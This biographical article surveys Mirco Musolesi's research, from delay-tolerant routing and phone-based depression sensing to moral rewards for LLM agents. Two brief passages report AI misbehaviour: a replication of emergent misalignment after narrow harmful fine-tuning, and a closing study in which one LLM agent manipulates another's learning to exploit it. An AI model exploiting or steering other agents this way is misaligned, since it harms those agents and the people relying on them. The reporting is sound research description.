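# Mirco Musolesi: from mobile systems research to machine ethics at UCL

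## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Mirco Musolesi is a computer scientist and a full professor at both University College London (UCL) and the University of Bologna. His current research is mostly about artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. He studies how these agents can come to cooperate with each other, and how to make an agent follow a stated moral principle. Before that, he worked for well over a decade on networks of moving devices and on what phones reveal about the people who carry them.

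Four fields recur in his work. The oldest is ubiquitous computing, the study of computing built into everyday objects and devices that people carry, especially phones and sensors. For example, a phone might delay a notification until its owner has stopped walking.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Musolesi's group has used a standard version, Q-learning, in simple games. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After every move, it shifts the relevant estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for its new situation, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random in case another action is better.

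Multi-agent learning is reinforcement learning with several agents, where each agent's results depend on what the others learn. This makes the problem much harder, since an agent's estimates can become wrong as the others change. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) describes a second difficulty, assigning credit. The return on an action depends partly on what the other agents learn from it, which the immediate reward does not include. An agent that cheats its partner gains points at once, but the partner's refusal to cooperate may come many rounds later, when nothing connects it to the cheating.

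Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into the decisions of artificial agents. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) treat this goal as fundamentally different from the usual goal of AI, which is to make a system good at a specific task. Everyone agrees on what a chess program should achieve, but people disagree about what counts as acting well, so a researcher in this field has to choose a moral standard as well as a training method.

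### The career in order

The best source for the dates is *Mirco Musolesi*, a profile he wrote in the first person for the website of MENTOR, a research project that applies machine learning to the control of search-and-rescue systems after natural disasters. Musolesi is an associated investigator on the project for Bologna.

Musolesi received his Laurea in Electronic Engineering from Bologna in December 2002, a degree he compares roughly to a British MSci. He prepared his dissertation in London from June to December of that year, as a research assistant in UCL's Department of Computer Science. He worked there on XMIDDLE, a project on software that lets mobile devices share data. In the roughly ten months between his degree and his doctorate, he worked as a software engineer at two companies, E-Tree and Kion. He also spent the summer of 2003 as an intern in Valérie Issarny's Arles group at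 INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, at Rocquencourt near Paris.

In October 2003 he returned to UCL to begin a doctorate under Cecilia Mascolo. While still a doctoral student, he became a research fellow on a UCL project called CREAM in October 2005. He received his doctorate in May 2007 and remained a research fellow on the project until that August.

Musolesi then held two postdoctoral posts. From September 2007 to August 2008, he worked on the MetroSense project in Andrew Campbell's Sensor Networks Group at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. From September 2008 to October 2009, he was at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory. Mascolo had moved there in March 2008, according to the dates in IMDEA Networks' *Dr Cecilia Mascolo*.

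His first lectureship was at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, from November 2009 to August 2011. He moved to the University of Birmingham as Senior Lecturer in September 2011 and became Reader, the British rank just below full professor, in March 2014. According to ScholarLink's *Dr. Mirco Musolesi*, a profile on a site for applicants to graduate school, he was still Senior Lecturer in Networked Systems when UCL hired him. The promotion to Reader comes from Musolesi's own account, which is the more reliable source.

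He rejoined UCL in June 2015 as Reader in Data Science in the Department of Geography. His background in network engineering was relevant there because phones record where people go, which interests geographers. The University of Bologna's catalogue of his publications, *Musolesi, Mirco*, includes two studies that would suit a geography department. A 2017 study used urban data to examine cultural differences in eating and drinking, and a 2018 study used mobile phone data to compare ways to contain disease by targeting particular places. UCL made him full professor in October 2019, and in September 2020 he moved to its Department of Computer Science as Professor of Computer Science.

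Musolesi has held both his Bologna and London chairs since October 2019. The Bologna post is a full professorship in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering, where he teaches and does research. The University of Bologna's *Mirco Musolesi* lists him as teaching a course called Autonomous and Adaptive Systems from February to June 2025, for master's students in artificial intelligence and in computer engineering, and a smaller project course on the same subject for the computer engineering students. The subject is close to that of his research in London.

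The name of his UCL laboratory has changed too. *Mirco Musolesi*, an author biography on the reading platform Fable, describes him as leader of the Intelligent Social Systems Lab, which had focused on intelligent systems designed around mathematical models of human behaviour and social dynamics. It adds that he had "more recently" become interested in autonomous systems. By early 2025, Tennant, one of the group's doctoral researchers, was calling it the Machine Intelligence Lab on her website. Although the new name omits "social", much of the group's work on agents is still about how they treat one another.

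### The Alan Turing Institute

Musolesi also had a connection with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, though its extent is only partly clear. The Institute, along with public research grants for projects on mobile networks and on privacy in connected devices, supported the work behind *Sensing and Modeling Human Behavior Using Social Media and Mobile Data* (2017), a chapter he co-wrote. He listed the Institute as one of his three affiliations, with UCL and Bologna, in the 2019 paper on partner selection and again in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021).

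An affiliation on a paper is weaker evidence than a fellowship, and the evidence for the fellowship is the Fable biography, which calls him a "Turing Fellow". The biography is undated, but it describes him as Full Professor of Data Science at UCL and Full Professor at Bologna. He held those two titles together only from October 2019 until he changed departments in September 2020, so it was probably written in that period. He does not mention the Institute in his own career account. Its fellowships could also be short. Mascolo held one from October 2016 to September 2018, as she records in University of Cambridge's *Professional History*. It is reasonable to conclude that Musolesi was a Turing Fellow around 2020 and had some tie to the Institute until 2021, but there is no good evidence that he is a fellow now.

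### Supervisor, host and co-authors

Mascolo had followed a similar path before him. She took her first degree at Bologna in 1995 and her doctorate there in 2001, and worked at UCL from August 1999 to February 2008, rising from research fellow to Reader. She has been Full Professor of Mobile Systems at Cambridge since October 2014, and directs a centre for mobile and wearable systems there. She still works in the field in which she trained Musolesi and has applied it to medicine. From 2019 to 2024 she held a large European grant for using mobile devices to diagnose illness from sound. Musolesi did somewhat similar early work on phones and well-being before he turned to agents.

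Musolesi worked with Campbell, his host at Dartmouth, in the same early period. He spent a year on MetroSense, a project to gather data through sensors that people carry in daily life, above all in their phones. That work led towards the field studies he did over the following decade.

Stephen Hailes, a computer scientist at UCL, has been Musolesi's most constant senior collaborator on the later work. He co-wrote the papers on cooperation among learning agents and those on machine ethics. The two have been at the same university for long stretches, but Hailes did not supervise Musolesi's doctorate.

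Nicolas Anastassacos was a doctoral student at UCL, supervised jointly by Musolesi and Hailes and funded by the Turing Institute. He had studied computational cognitive science at Edinburgh and then machine learning at UCL. His research tested whether two mechanisms that human societies use to restrain selfish people, the freedom to choose one's partners and the fear of a bad reputation, would also work on self-interested programs. He is first author of both the 2019 and the 2021 paper. The 2021 paper, which Julián García of Monash University co-authored, draws heavily on evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation.

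Elizaveta Tennant took a degree in psychology and language sciences at UCL in 2019, then spent a year at Cambridge on a research degree in psychology, for which she studied political behaviour on Twitter. She worked at two start-ups and at JPMorgan before starting a doctorate in computer science at UCL in 2022. With Hailes and Musolesi, she has turned ideas from moral philosophy into rewards for artificial agents, first for simple learners and later for language models.

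Tennant's background in psychology still shows in how she frames the problem. In January 2026 she gave an invited talk, *Between Rules and Reasoning*, at a workshop on machine ethics in Singapore. Its abstract asks whether a machine that learns morality from examples understands anything of what is at stake or merely mimics the behaviour. She places the available methods on a spectrum, from systems that infer ethics from data to systems bound by rigid formal logic, and argues that neither extreme has succeeded alone. She proposes writing the moral goal down formally and then letting the agent learn to pursue it.

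Tennant was still a doctoral candidate in February 2026, according to the biography printed with that abstract, although her website gives an end date of 2025. She joined Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher in 2025. She also works on alignment outside Musolesi's group. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025), she and three colleagues on a training course reproduced the finding that a language model can become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and got the same effect in a smaller model trained on dangerous medical advice.

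Olivia Macmillan-Scott has pursued a doctorate in the same UCL department, under Musolesi and Nils Metternich, on rational and irrational behaviour in systems of several agents. She has applied this work to political science and the study of conflict, partly using agents built on language models. She too took an unusual route, with a first degree in mathematics, conflict studies and Arabic. A Leverhulme Trust training programme in the "ecological study of the brain", an uncommon source of funding for computer science, has paid for both her doctorate and Tennant's. During her doctorate she spent six months as a research intern in the Turing Institute's defence and national security programme.

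Giorgio Franceschelli is Musolesi's main collaborator in Italy. Musolesi supervised his doctorate at Bologna, with Paolo Torroni as co-supervisor. Franceschelli's thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (2025), combines Musolesi's usual training method with the question of whether and how generative models can be creative, which the London students have mostly not studied. Franceschelli received the degree in April 2025 and stayed in the department, where he is a research fellow (University of Bologna, *Giorgio Franceschelli*) and teaching tutor. Also in April 2025, he became a lecturer on generative AI and creativity for an online course from the University of Urbino. He is also interested in intellectual property and art history, and has written with Musolesi about creativity in language models and methods for training them.

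## Field and observational studies of people through their phones

Musolesi's doctorate dealt with how to get a message from one moving device to another when the two may never be connected. Most research on networks of mobile devices assumed an unbroken path from sender to receiver. Musolesi, Hailes and Mascolo, in *Adaptive Routing for Intermittently Connected Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (2005), called this a poor assumption, particularly where devices are few or unevenly spread. In his thesis, *Context-aware Adaptive Routing for Delay Tolerant Networking* (2007), Musolesi gives the example of a bus that carries a wireless device between villages in rural India with no link to each other or to the internet. The device picks up email in one village and drops it off in others.

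This is a delay-tolerant network, in which devices store messages and pass them on when they meet, with no permanent connection between sender and receiver. The crudest method is epidemic routing, where every device copies each message to every device it meets. The message will reach its recipient if people's movements allow it, but this takes a very large number of transmissions. Musolesi wanted to send a single copy, which meant choosing one good carrier. To choose well, a device has to predict who will meet whom, so the engineering problem became partly a question about human behaviour.

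### The community-based mobility model

Researchers had few records of real movement to test their networks on, so they relied on simulations, which usually moved people at random. In the Random Way-Point model, for example, each person walks to a random point, pauses, and sets off for another. But as Musolesi wrote in the thesis, "mobile networks are social networks after all", and real people keep going back to the same colleagues, friends and relatives.

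Musolesi and Mascolo (2006) built a simulation on that idea in *A Community Based Mobility Model for Ad Hoc Network Research*, which extended a version they had published with Hailes two years earlier. The model starts with a table that gives the strength of the tie between each pair of people, from 0 to 1. An algorithm then divides the people into communities by repeatedly cutting the links that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between people, since these tend to join separate groups. It stops when another cut would make the division worse. The model places each community in a random square of a grid, and everyone begins by walking to a random point in their own community's square.

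Social ties also determine where people go next. When a person arrives, the model scores every square by the average strength of that person's ties to the others heading there. An empty square scores zero. The person then walks to a random point in the square with the highest score.

The paper's example has ten people in three communities. Person A has ties of 0.76 to B and 0.64 to C, who belong to A's community. While B and C stay in the community's home square, that square scores 0.70 for A, against 0.09 for the square of the community made up of H, I and L. If B and C set off for that second square, the home square's score drops to zero and the second square's rises to 0.33, so A follows them. The model can also switch to a different table of ties every few hours, so that people move from their colleagues in the afternoon to their families in the evening.

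To test the model, Musolesi and Mascolo simulated 100 people for a day in an area five kilometres square. They compared the results with records from Intel's laboratory in Cambridge, which had given people Bluetooth devices that logged who was near whom. The most useful comparison was of the time between contacts, because a message may have to wait that long. In the Intel data these gaps roughly followed a power law over a wide range, so very long gaps were uncommon but still happened. The community model produced the same pattern. Random movement produced an exponential distribution, in which long gaps almost disappear, so a network tested with random movement can look faster than it would be in practice.

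The model's curve matched Intel's in general shape, but its slope often differed. The match also depended on some people having ties outside their own community. When the communities were completely isolated, the model gave an exponential distribution too. The ties in the test were also artificial. The comparison therefore supports using the model to generate realistic meetings, but it is weaker evidence that friendship causes people to move as they do.

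### How CAR chooses a carrier

Musolesi designed Context-aware Adaptive Routing (CAR) to choose the carrier. If the recipient can be reached through other connected devices, CAR delivers the message at once. Otherwise it gives the message to the device in the sender's connected group with the best chance of delivering it later. In Musolesi and Mascolo's example in *CAR*, the sender has a delivery score of 0.2 and its three neighbours have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The message goes to the neighbour with 0.7, which stores it, moves to the recipient's group and hands it over.

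Each device calculates its own score from two quantities. The first is how quickly its surroundings change, measured as the number of neighbours it gained or lost over a period divided by all the neighbours it had in that period. A device that meets many others has more chances to meet the recipient. The second is 1 if the device is currently in the same group as the recipient and 0 if it isn't.

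CAR forecasts these values with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new observation and does not need to store the whole history. Two devices that separated ten seconds ago after hours together would score 0 on present contact, but the filter would still predict a value close to 1. The final score is a weighted sum of the two predictions. In the main simulations, the best weights were 0.25 for changing neighbours and 0.75 for contact with the recipient.

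Those simulations used the community model, which favours CAR because people in it tend to return to those they have met before. Musolesi and Mascolo also ran a harder test, using records of the wireless access points people had connected to on the Dartmouth campus. They simulated 200 devices over eight hours and sent 1,000 messages between random pairs.

| Method | Messages delivered | Transmissions |
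|---|---|---|
| Epidemic routing | 62.7% | 262,456 |
| CAR | 49.9% | 15,189 |
| Random choice of carrier | 28.5% | 23,961 |
| Flooding, without storing messages | 9.6% | 39,890 |
| Spray and Wait, 10 copies | 6.5% | 3,180 |

CAR delivered about four-fifths as many messages as epidemic routing with roughly one-seventeenth of the transmissions. The method that chose a carrier at random was otherwise identical to CAR, so the difference of 21 percentage points between them comes from CAR's predictions. Spray and Wait hands out a fixed number of copies and then waits for a holder to meet the recipient directly, which seldom happened on this campus.

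CAR also assumes that every device will carry other people's messages, even though this uses the device's memory and battery. Musolesi and Mascolo did not consider devices that do not carry them. Such selfish behaviour became central to Musolesi's later simulations of cooperation.

### Phones as sensors

CAR used records of contact between devices to move messages. In his postdoctoral work, Musolesi began to use similar data to learn about the people carrying the devices. CenceMe, a system from Campbell's group at Dartmouth, used people's phones to work out what they were doing and shared this with their friends on Facebook and MySpace. *Sensing Meets Mobile Social Networks* (Miluzzo, Lane and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team built it for an ordinary Nokia N95.

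The software recorded movement, sound, location and nearby Bluetooth devices, and it took photographs at random moments when the owner pressed a key or received a call. The phone did the simpler analysis, such as using the movement sensor to detect whether its owner was sitting, standing, walking or running. A server then combined these results into more complex descriptions of what the person was doing and with whom. This division saved power and let the phone keep working when it had no signal.

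It also offered some privacy. The phone deleted sound and movement recordings once it had classified them, and users could switch off any of the five kinds of sensing. But it still uploaded their coordinates and the identifiers of nearby Bluetooth devices, which are revealing in themselves.

Twenty-two students and staff used CenceMe continuously for three weeks. They looked at their friends' status only occasionally, but expected it to be accurate and current when they did. This is useful evidence of how people used such a system, although findings from a small group at one college may not apply to the wider public. Dartmouth College's Smartphone Sensing Group describes CenceMe as the first mobile sensing app released when Apple's App Store opened in 2008.

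EmotionSense turned the same approach into a tool for psychologists, who had mostly relied on laboratory studies and people's own reports. *EmotionSense* (2010), by Rachuri, Musolesi and colleagues, describes a system that used phones to detect who was speaking, what emotion their voice conveyed and who else was nearby. The phone itself analysed the speech, and researchers could then relate conversations to activity and location. Rachuri and colleagues tested accuracy and battery use in several small experiments on Nokia phones before a real deployment. Musolesi called the system "potentially a revolutionary platform for social psychologists" in the University of St Andrews' *Phones know how you feel*. One difficulty is that the emotion a person's voice expresses may not be the one they feel.

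The community model had assumed that people go where their friends are. Musolesi also returned to this link between friendship and movement with data from real phones. *Interdependence and Predictability of Human Mobility and Social Interactions* (De Domenico, Lima and Musolesi, 2012) examined how to use a person's social ties to predict where that person will go. They presented the work at a workshop for the Nokia Mobile Data Challenge, a research competition based on phone data.

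### Trajectories of Depression

*Trajectories of Depression* (Canzian and Musolesi, 2015), Musolesi's best-known study from this period, examines whether a phone's location record alone can show that its owner's mood is getting worse. Doctors usually assess depression through interviews and questionnaires, which take time and depend on memory. Canzian and Musolesi wanted a method that would eventually require no input from the patient, since people with severe depression may be unwilling or unable to report how they feel.

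They released a free Android app, MoodTraces, in September 2014 and analysed the data it had gathered by mid-June 2015. They recruited through academic mailing lists, social media and charities, and entered people who answered often enough in a lottery for a phone and five £10 vouchers. The app had 184 installations, but only 28 people provided enough usable data. These 15 men and 13 women had an average age of 31, and 17 were students or academics. The study followed each person for 71 days on average.

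To measure depression, Canzian and Musolesi adapted the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on eight symptoms. Respondents normally report how often they have had each symptom in the past two weeks, which gives a total between 0 and 24. MoodTraces users instead reported every day whether they had had each symptom that day, and their score was calculated from the previous 14 days of answers. Users also reported whether they were at home or at work, and this answer was checked against the users' location to catch careless replies. Canzian and Musolesi discarded questionnaires that failed this check, along with the tenth that users completed fastest.

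From the phone's location they built a mobility trace, a time-stamped record of where a person has been. They summarised each trace with eight measures:

- the total distance travelled
- the greatest distance between any two places visited
- the typical distance of those places from their centre, weighted by time spent
- how much the length of trips varied
- the greatest distance from home
- the number of different places visited
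- how many of the person's ten most frequent places they visited
- a routine index, which compares where the person was with where they were at the same hour on other days

Movement on a single day was only weakly related to the depression score, with an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.23, depending on the measure. Over 14 days the average rose to between 0.34 and 0.43, and was highest for the greatest distance between two places. For that measure, Canzian and Musolesi found a statistically significant relation in 18 of the 28 people, but some people travelled less as their scores rose and others travelled more. The averages therefore ignore the direction of each correlation, which makes them positive even when there is no real relation.

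Canzian and Musolesi then trained a classifier to detect when a person's score was unusually high, meaning more than one standard deviation above that person's average. Using 14 days of movement data, models trained separately for each person detected 71% of the unusually bad days and correctly ruled out 87% of the others. A single model trained on everyone's data detected 74% of the bad days and ruled out 78% of the others. Accuracy fell slowly as the models predicted further ahead, up to two weeks.

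These figures are promising, but about half of the personal models' warnings could be wrong. If 16 days in every 100 are unusually bad, roughly what a bell-shaped distribution would give, the models would correctly flag about 11 of them and raise about 11 false alarms.

The study's testing method probably also overstates the models' accuracy. Each score covers 14 days, so the scores for two successive days share 13 days of answers, and the movement measures overlap in the same way. Canzian and Musolesi trained each model on all days but one, then tested it on the remaining day. The training data therefore included the days just before and after, which had almost the same data as the test day. This could also explain why accuracy fell so slowly for predictions further ahead. A stricter test would hold back whole weeks for the personal models and all of a person's data for the general one.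 The overlap also makes the correlations seem more certain than they are, because the usual significance test treats every day as independent.

The study was observational, so it cannot show whether low mood changes how people move, whether moving less lowers their mood, or whether something else, such as exams or illness, causes both. Most participants had no symptoms or mild ones, so the results provide little evidence about patients with severe depression. The PHQ-8 score is also self-reported and is not a diagnosis. Canzian and Musolesi planned to study people with clinical diagnoses next.

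The study was nonetheless the overall winner of the Ten-Year Impact Award at UbiComp, the main conference on ubiquitous computing, held in Espoo, Finland, in October 2025. UbiComp's *Awards* (2025) credits it as the first study to show convincingly that location traces can reveal depressive states, and says that much of the later research on passive monitoring builds directly on it. It also describes the study as validated against "clinical gold-standard measures", which is a generous description of a daily adaptation of a self-report questionnaire. Musolesi also co-authored a paper at the same conference with Kwon, Aledavood and colleagues (2025) on using such technology to improve patients' outcomes in clinical settings.

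Later research has made the link between location and depression less clear. *The Relationship between Mobile Phone Location Sensor Data and Depressive Symptom Severity* (2016) reports an attempt to replicate and extend earlier work with 48 college students over ten weeks. It had more participants than MoodTraces but measured depression only at the start and end, so it was better suited to comparing people than to following one person's changes. *Using Passive Sensing to Identify Depression* (2024) notes that findings on mobility differ between studies and suggests that weak methods may be the reason. It cites a systematic review by Trifan and colleagues that called for larger samples and further validation. The link between movement and mood is plausible and much studied, but the MoodTraces accuracy figures, which come from 28 volunteers, are not a reliable guide to how a medical product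 would perform.

### Identifying people from metadata

A phone that can detect a change in mood holds sensitive information, even if it never records what its owner says. Musolesi studied a related risk on social media. Metadata is information attached to a message other than its content, such as the time of posting. Many organisations treat it as harmless, and Perez, Musolesi and Stringhini (2018) tested that belief on Twitter in *You Are Your Metadata*.

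They systematically combined individual metadata fields and trained several machine-learning algorithms to decide which account a new tweet came from. They then altered part of the training data to see whether this would hide the users. Even with 60% altered, they still matched tweets to accounts with more than 95% accuracy.

The method can identify who wrote a new tweet only if it already has earlier tweets from the same account. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to publish a dataset, because removing names and message text does not make the data anonymous if someone can match what remains to a known account. Perez and colleagues expect the same difficulty on most other social media platforms.

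## Experiments with artificial agents, from simple learners to language models

Musolesi's later experiments study selfishness, which his work on CAR had left out. The community mobility model had simulated social behaviour, but its designers wrote the rules. In the later work, agents learn from rewards how to treat each other. The researchers can change one feature of the agents' world, or of their rewards, and see whether cooperation follows. These experiments give better evidence about causes than the phone studies could, but only for very simple worlds.

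### The prisoner's dilemma and the choice of partners

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the points in the version that Musolesi's group has used most, with the first player's points given first:

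| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the iterated version they play many rounds, so each can respond to what the other did before. A well-known strategy called tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.

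In the 2019 paper on partner selection, Anastassacos and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was their own points. Before each game, an agent saw the last move of every other agent and picked one to play against, and the chosen agent could not refuse. When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them, but cooperators therefore played more games and had more chances to earn points. Some agents then learned tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and retaliating against defectors, so exploitation stopped being worthwhile. After about 15,000 training episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

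An agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, so other agents chose it less often. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most for part of the training, although they depended on others to punish defectors. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) calls partner selection a robust mechanism and cites a second study of Q-learning agents that supports it. It also points out that the 2019 design reduces an agent's reputation to a single action. Researchers have since extended this work to language models, and *CoopEval* (2026) benchmarks mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among them.

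### Moral rewards for simple learners

Partner selection changes an agent's surroundings and leaves the agent selfish. Tennant's experiments with Hailes and Musolesi change the reward itself. They use an intrinsic moral reward, which scores an agent's choice by a stated moral principle, in place of or in addition to the points the game pays. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared a selfish agent with five moral ones:

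- The utilitarian agent earns the two players' combined points.
- The norm-following agent loses 5 if it defects against a player who cooperated last time, and otherwise earns nothing.
- The kindness agent earns 5 whenever it cooperates.
- The equality agent earns 1 if the two players get the same points, and less as the gap between them grows.
- The mixed agent's reward gives equal weight to equality and kindness.

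The first reward is based on an action's consequences and the second on a duty. The other three come from virtue ethics, which concerns whether an agent acts in line with good traits such as fairness.

Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every type, including its own, for 10,000 rounds, and ran each pairing 100 times. They used three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, in which each player gets 2 for mutual defection and a cooperator whose partner defects gets 1. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so the only motive to defect is greed. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff, and the only motive to defect is fear that the other player will.

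The utilitarian, norm-following, kindness and mixed agents ended up cooperating with each other in every run of all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the selfish agent exploited all four of them every time. Their rewards explain why they kept cooperating. The norm-following agent is not penalized for defecting against a defector, but it gains nothing by doing so, and its reward does not count the points it loses. The utilitarian agent's reward is the two players' combined points, which are higher when it is exploited (1 + 4) than when both defect (2 + 2). The selfish agent exploited these partners less often in the other games, in just over half of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and at most 43% in the stag hunt.

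The equality agent was harder to exploit but less cooperative. Two players who both defect get the same points, so mutual defection gives this agent the same reward as mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected against the selfish agent, which protected it, but two equality agents also ended in mutual defection half the time. It exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. At the original training length, rewarding equality produced less equality than the other moral rewards did, though much longer training slowly led the agent to cooperate.

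Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi then combined moral rewards with partner selection in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024). Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the eight other types. Four of the nine types were anti-social, including one rewarded for lowering the combined points. When most agents were utilitarian or kind, cooperation reached about 70%.

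The main result was that selfish agents, which defected nearly all the time in most populations, cooperated in about 40% of their games when equality agents were the majority. The equality agents cooperated about as often, which Tennant and colleagues believe drove the change. Although equality agents improved the selfish agents' behaviour the most, this population cooperated less overall than those with any other moral majority.

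When norm-following agents were the majority, they learned to pick habitual defectors as partners, because an agent that meets only defectors can never break a rule against defecting on cooperators. The defectors exploited them repeatedly. Norm-following agents earned the fewest game points of any type, though they often scored well on their own moral reward. The rule had worked among moral agents in fixed pairs, but it became self-defeating once agents could choose their partners.

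### Moral rewards for a language model

Developers often align language models with human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, object that the values in such a reward are implicit and depend on whom the developer asks. They tested whether they could instead train a language model with the explicit rewards from their earlier studies.

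They chose Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024, because many agents that run on people's own devices are likely to use models of that size. The prompt contained the payoff table and the previous round's moves, and the model had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). They left the names of the game and the moves out of the prompt to make the model less likely to repeat material about the prisoner's dilemma from its earlier training. They always instructed the model to get the highest possible score in points, even when the training reward was a moral one.

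The opponent was either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another language model that was learning at the same time. Training lasted 1,000 episodes. In each episode, the model played a small batch of games, and the training algorithm then adjusted it to favour answers that had earned more reward. Tennant and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and reported the average.

They compared four rewards. The game reward was the model's own points, and the norm reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who cooperated last time. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points, while the fourth reward added the norm penalty to the game points. If the opponent cooperated last time and does so again, the model earns:

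| Reward | For defecting | For cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 4 | 3 |
| Norm | −3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 4 | 6 |
| Game plus norm | 1 | 3 |

Only the game reward favours defection here. If the opponent defected last time and defects again, the norm reward is 0 for either move, and the two rewards that include the model's own points give 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The utilitarian reward is still higher for cooperating, at 4 compared with 2. Cooperating always adds two points to the total in this game, so a utilitarian agent never has a reason to defect.

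The model mostly learned what each reward favoured. With the game reward, it learned to defect. With the norm reward, it almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators and also cooperated more in general, which the norm does not require. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and still avoided defecting against cooperators. Results against a learning opponent were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

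The game reward taught the model to defect against tit-for-tat, which is odd because, after the first round, constant defection earns 1 point a round against that strategy, while constant cooperation earns 3. This probably happened because training credited each answer only with its immediate reward. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that the standard version of the training library, which Tennant and colleagues also used, cannot handle rewards that depend on earlier moves. If this explanation is right, the moral rewards taught the model to cooperate one move at a time, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could learn that cooperation earns more in the long run.

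Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They trained the model on game points for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, but during training it cooperated less than models trained only on the moral reward. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model's priorities changed, though it may still know how to play selfishly.

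### Transfer to other games, and its limits

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the trained models' good behaviour in one game carried over to others. They tried the models on four games with different payoffs, against an opponent that moved at random, and replaced the two answer words with "action3" and "action4". They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward an agent could have earned and the moral reward it earned.

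The norm-trained model did best. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, and it mostly defected after the opponent had defected, so it was responding to the opponent's last move. The utilitarian model's regret under the norm was just as low, but this is less impressive because it cooperated almost every time, and an agent that always cooperates can never break the norm.

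That habit failed in a game called defective coordination, where each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, the players' combined score averages 4 if the model always defects and 1 if it always cooperates. The utilitarian model still cooperated, so it did badly by the standard it had been trained on. Cooperating was always the right choice in its training game, so the model could do well there without learning to add up the points.

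Other tests suggest that the models relied partly on the wording of the prompt. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original words, the selfish model appeared moral and the morally trained models appeared less so, because each kept giving its usual answer. The new words avoided this problem, but they came in the same order as the old ones. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. The models handled milder reorderings and payoffs described in sentences. When a prompt gave no payoffs, such as one about whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for them to do it, the models' choices became more random, though the morally trained models still tended to cooperate.

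The experiment also could not establish whether training works better than instruction. Tennant and colleagues tried telling the untrained model to care about a moral value, but it so rarely gave a permitted answer that they could not measure any effect. A more capable model would allow a fairer test. The researchers also left out occasional runs in which the model never produced a permitted answer and so learned nothing.

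Larger models have had trouble with similar dilemmas. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated games with a strong moral context, where acting well conflicted with the agent's interests. None of the models behaved morally throughout. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, while Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both far larger than Gemma2-2b-it, scored lowest. The models behaved worse in the prisoner's dilemma and when their opponent's conduct was questionable. All of them are now well behind the best available, and the study did not train any of them on a moral reward. The results are evidence that greater size did not solve the problem in that generation, but they leave open whether the training method would work on larger models.

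### Influencing other learners, and flaws in learned rewards

In the simpler experiments, selfish agents exploited some of the moral ones. Garcia Segura, a researcher at UCL, worked with Hailes and Musolesi on a more active form of exploitation called opponent shaping, in which one agent influences what another learns by the way it plays. They used two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it. One, the ordinary learner, updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the learner had updated five times, so its training rewarded moves that benefited it through their effect on the learner.

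Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 point a round each. A shaper averaged 3.96 points a round while its opponent averaged 0.10, though the opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 point by defecting. The shaper cooperated enough early on to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped.

The same method also produced cooperation when the shaper benefited from it. In the stag hunt, both players' average rose from 1.30 to 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma altered so that the shaper gained most from mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation. These agents could only exchange single moves, while real ones could also negotiate or mislead each other in words. The result still suggests a risk for agents that keep learning after release, because the shaper needed no access to its opponent's internal workings.

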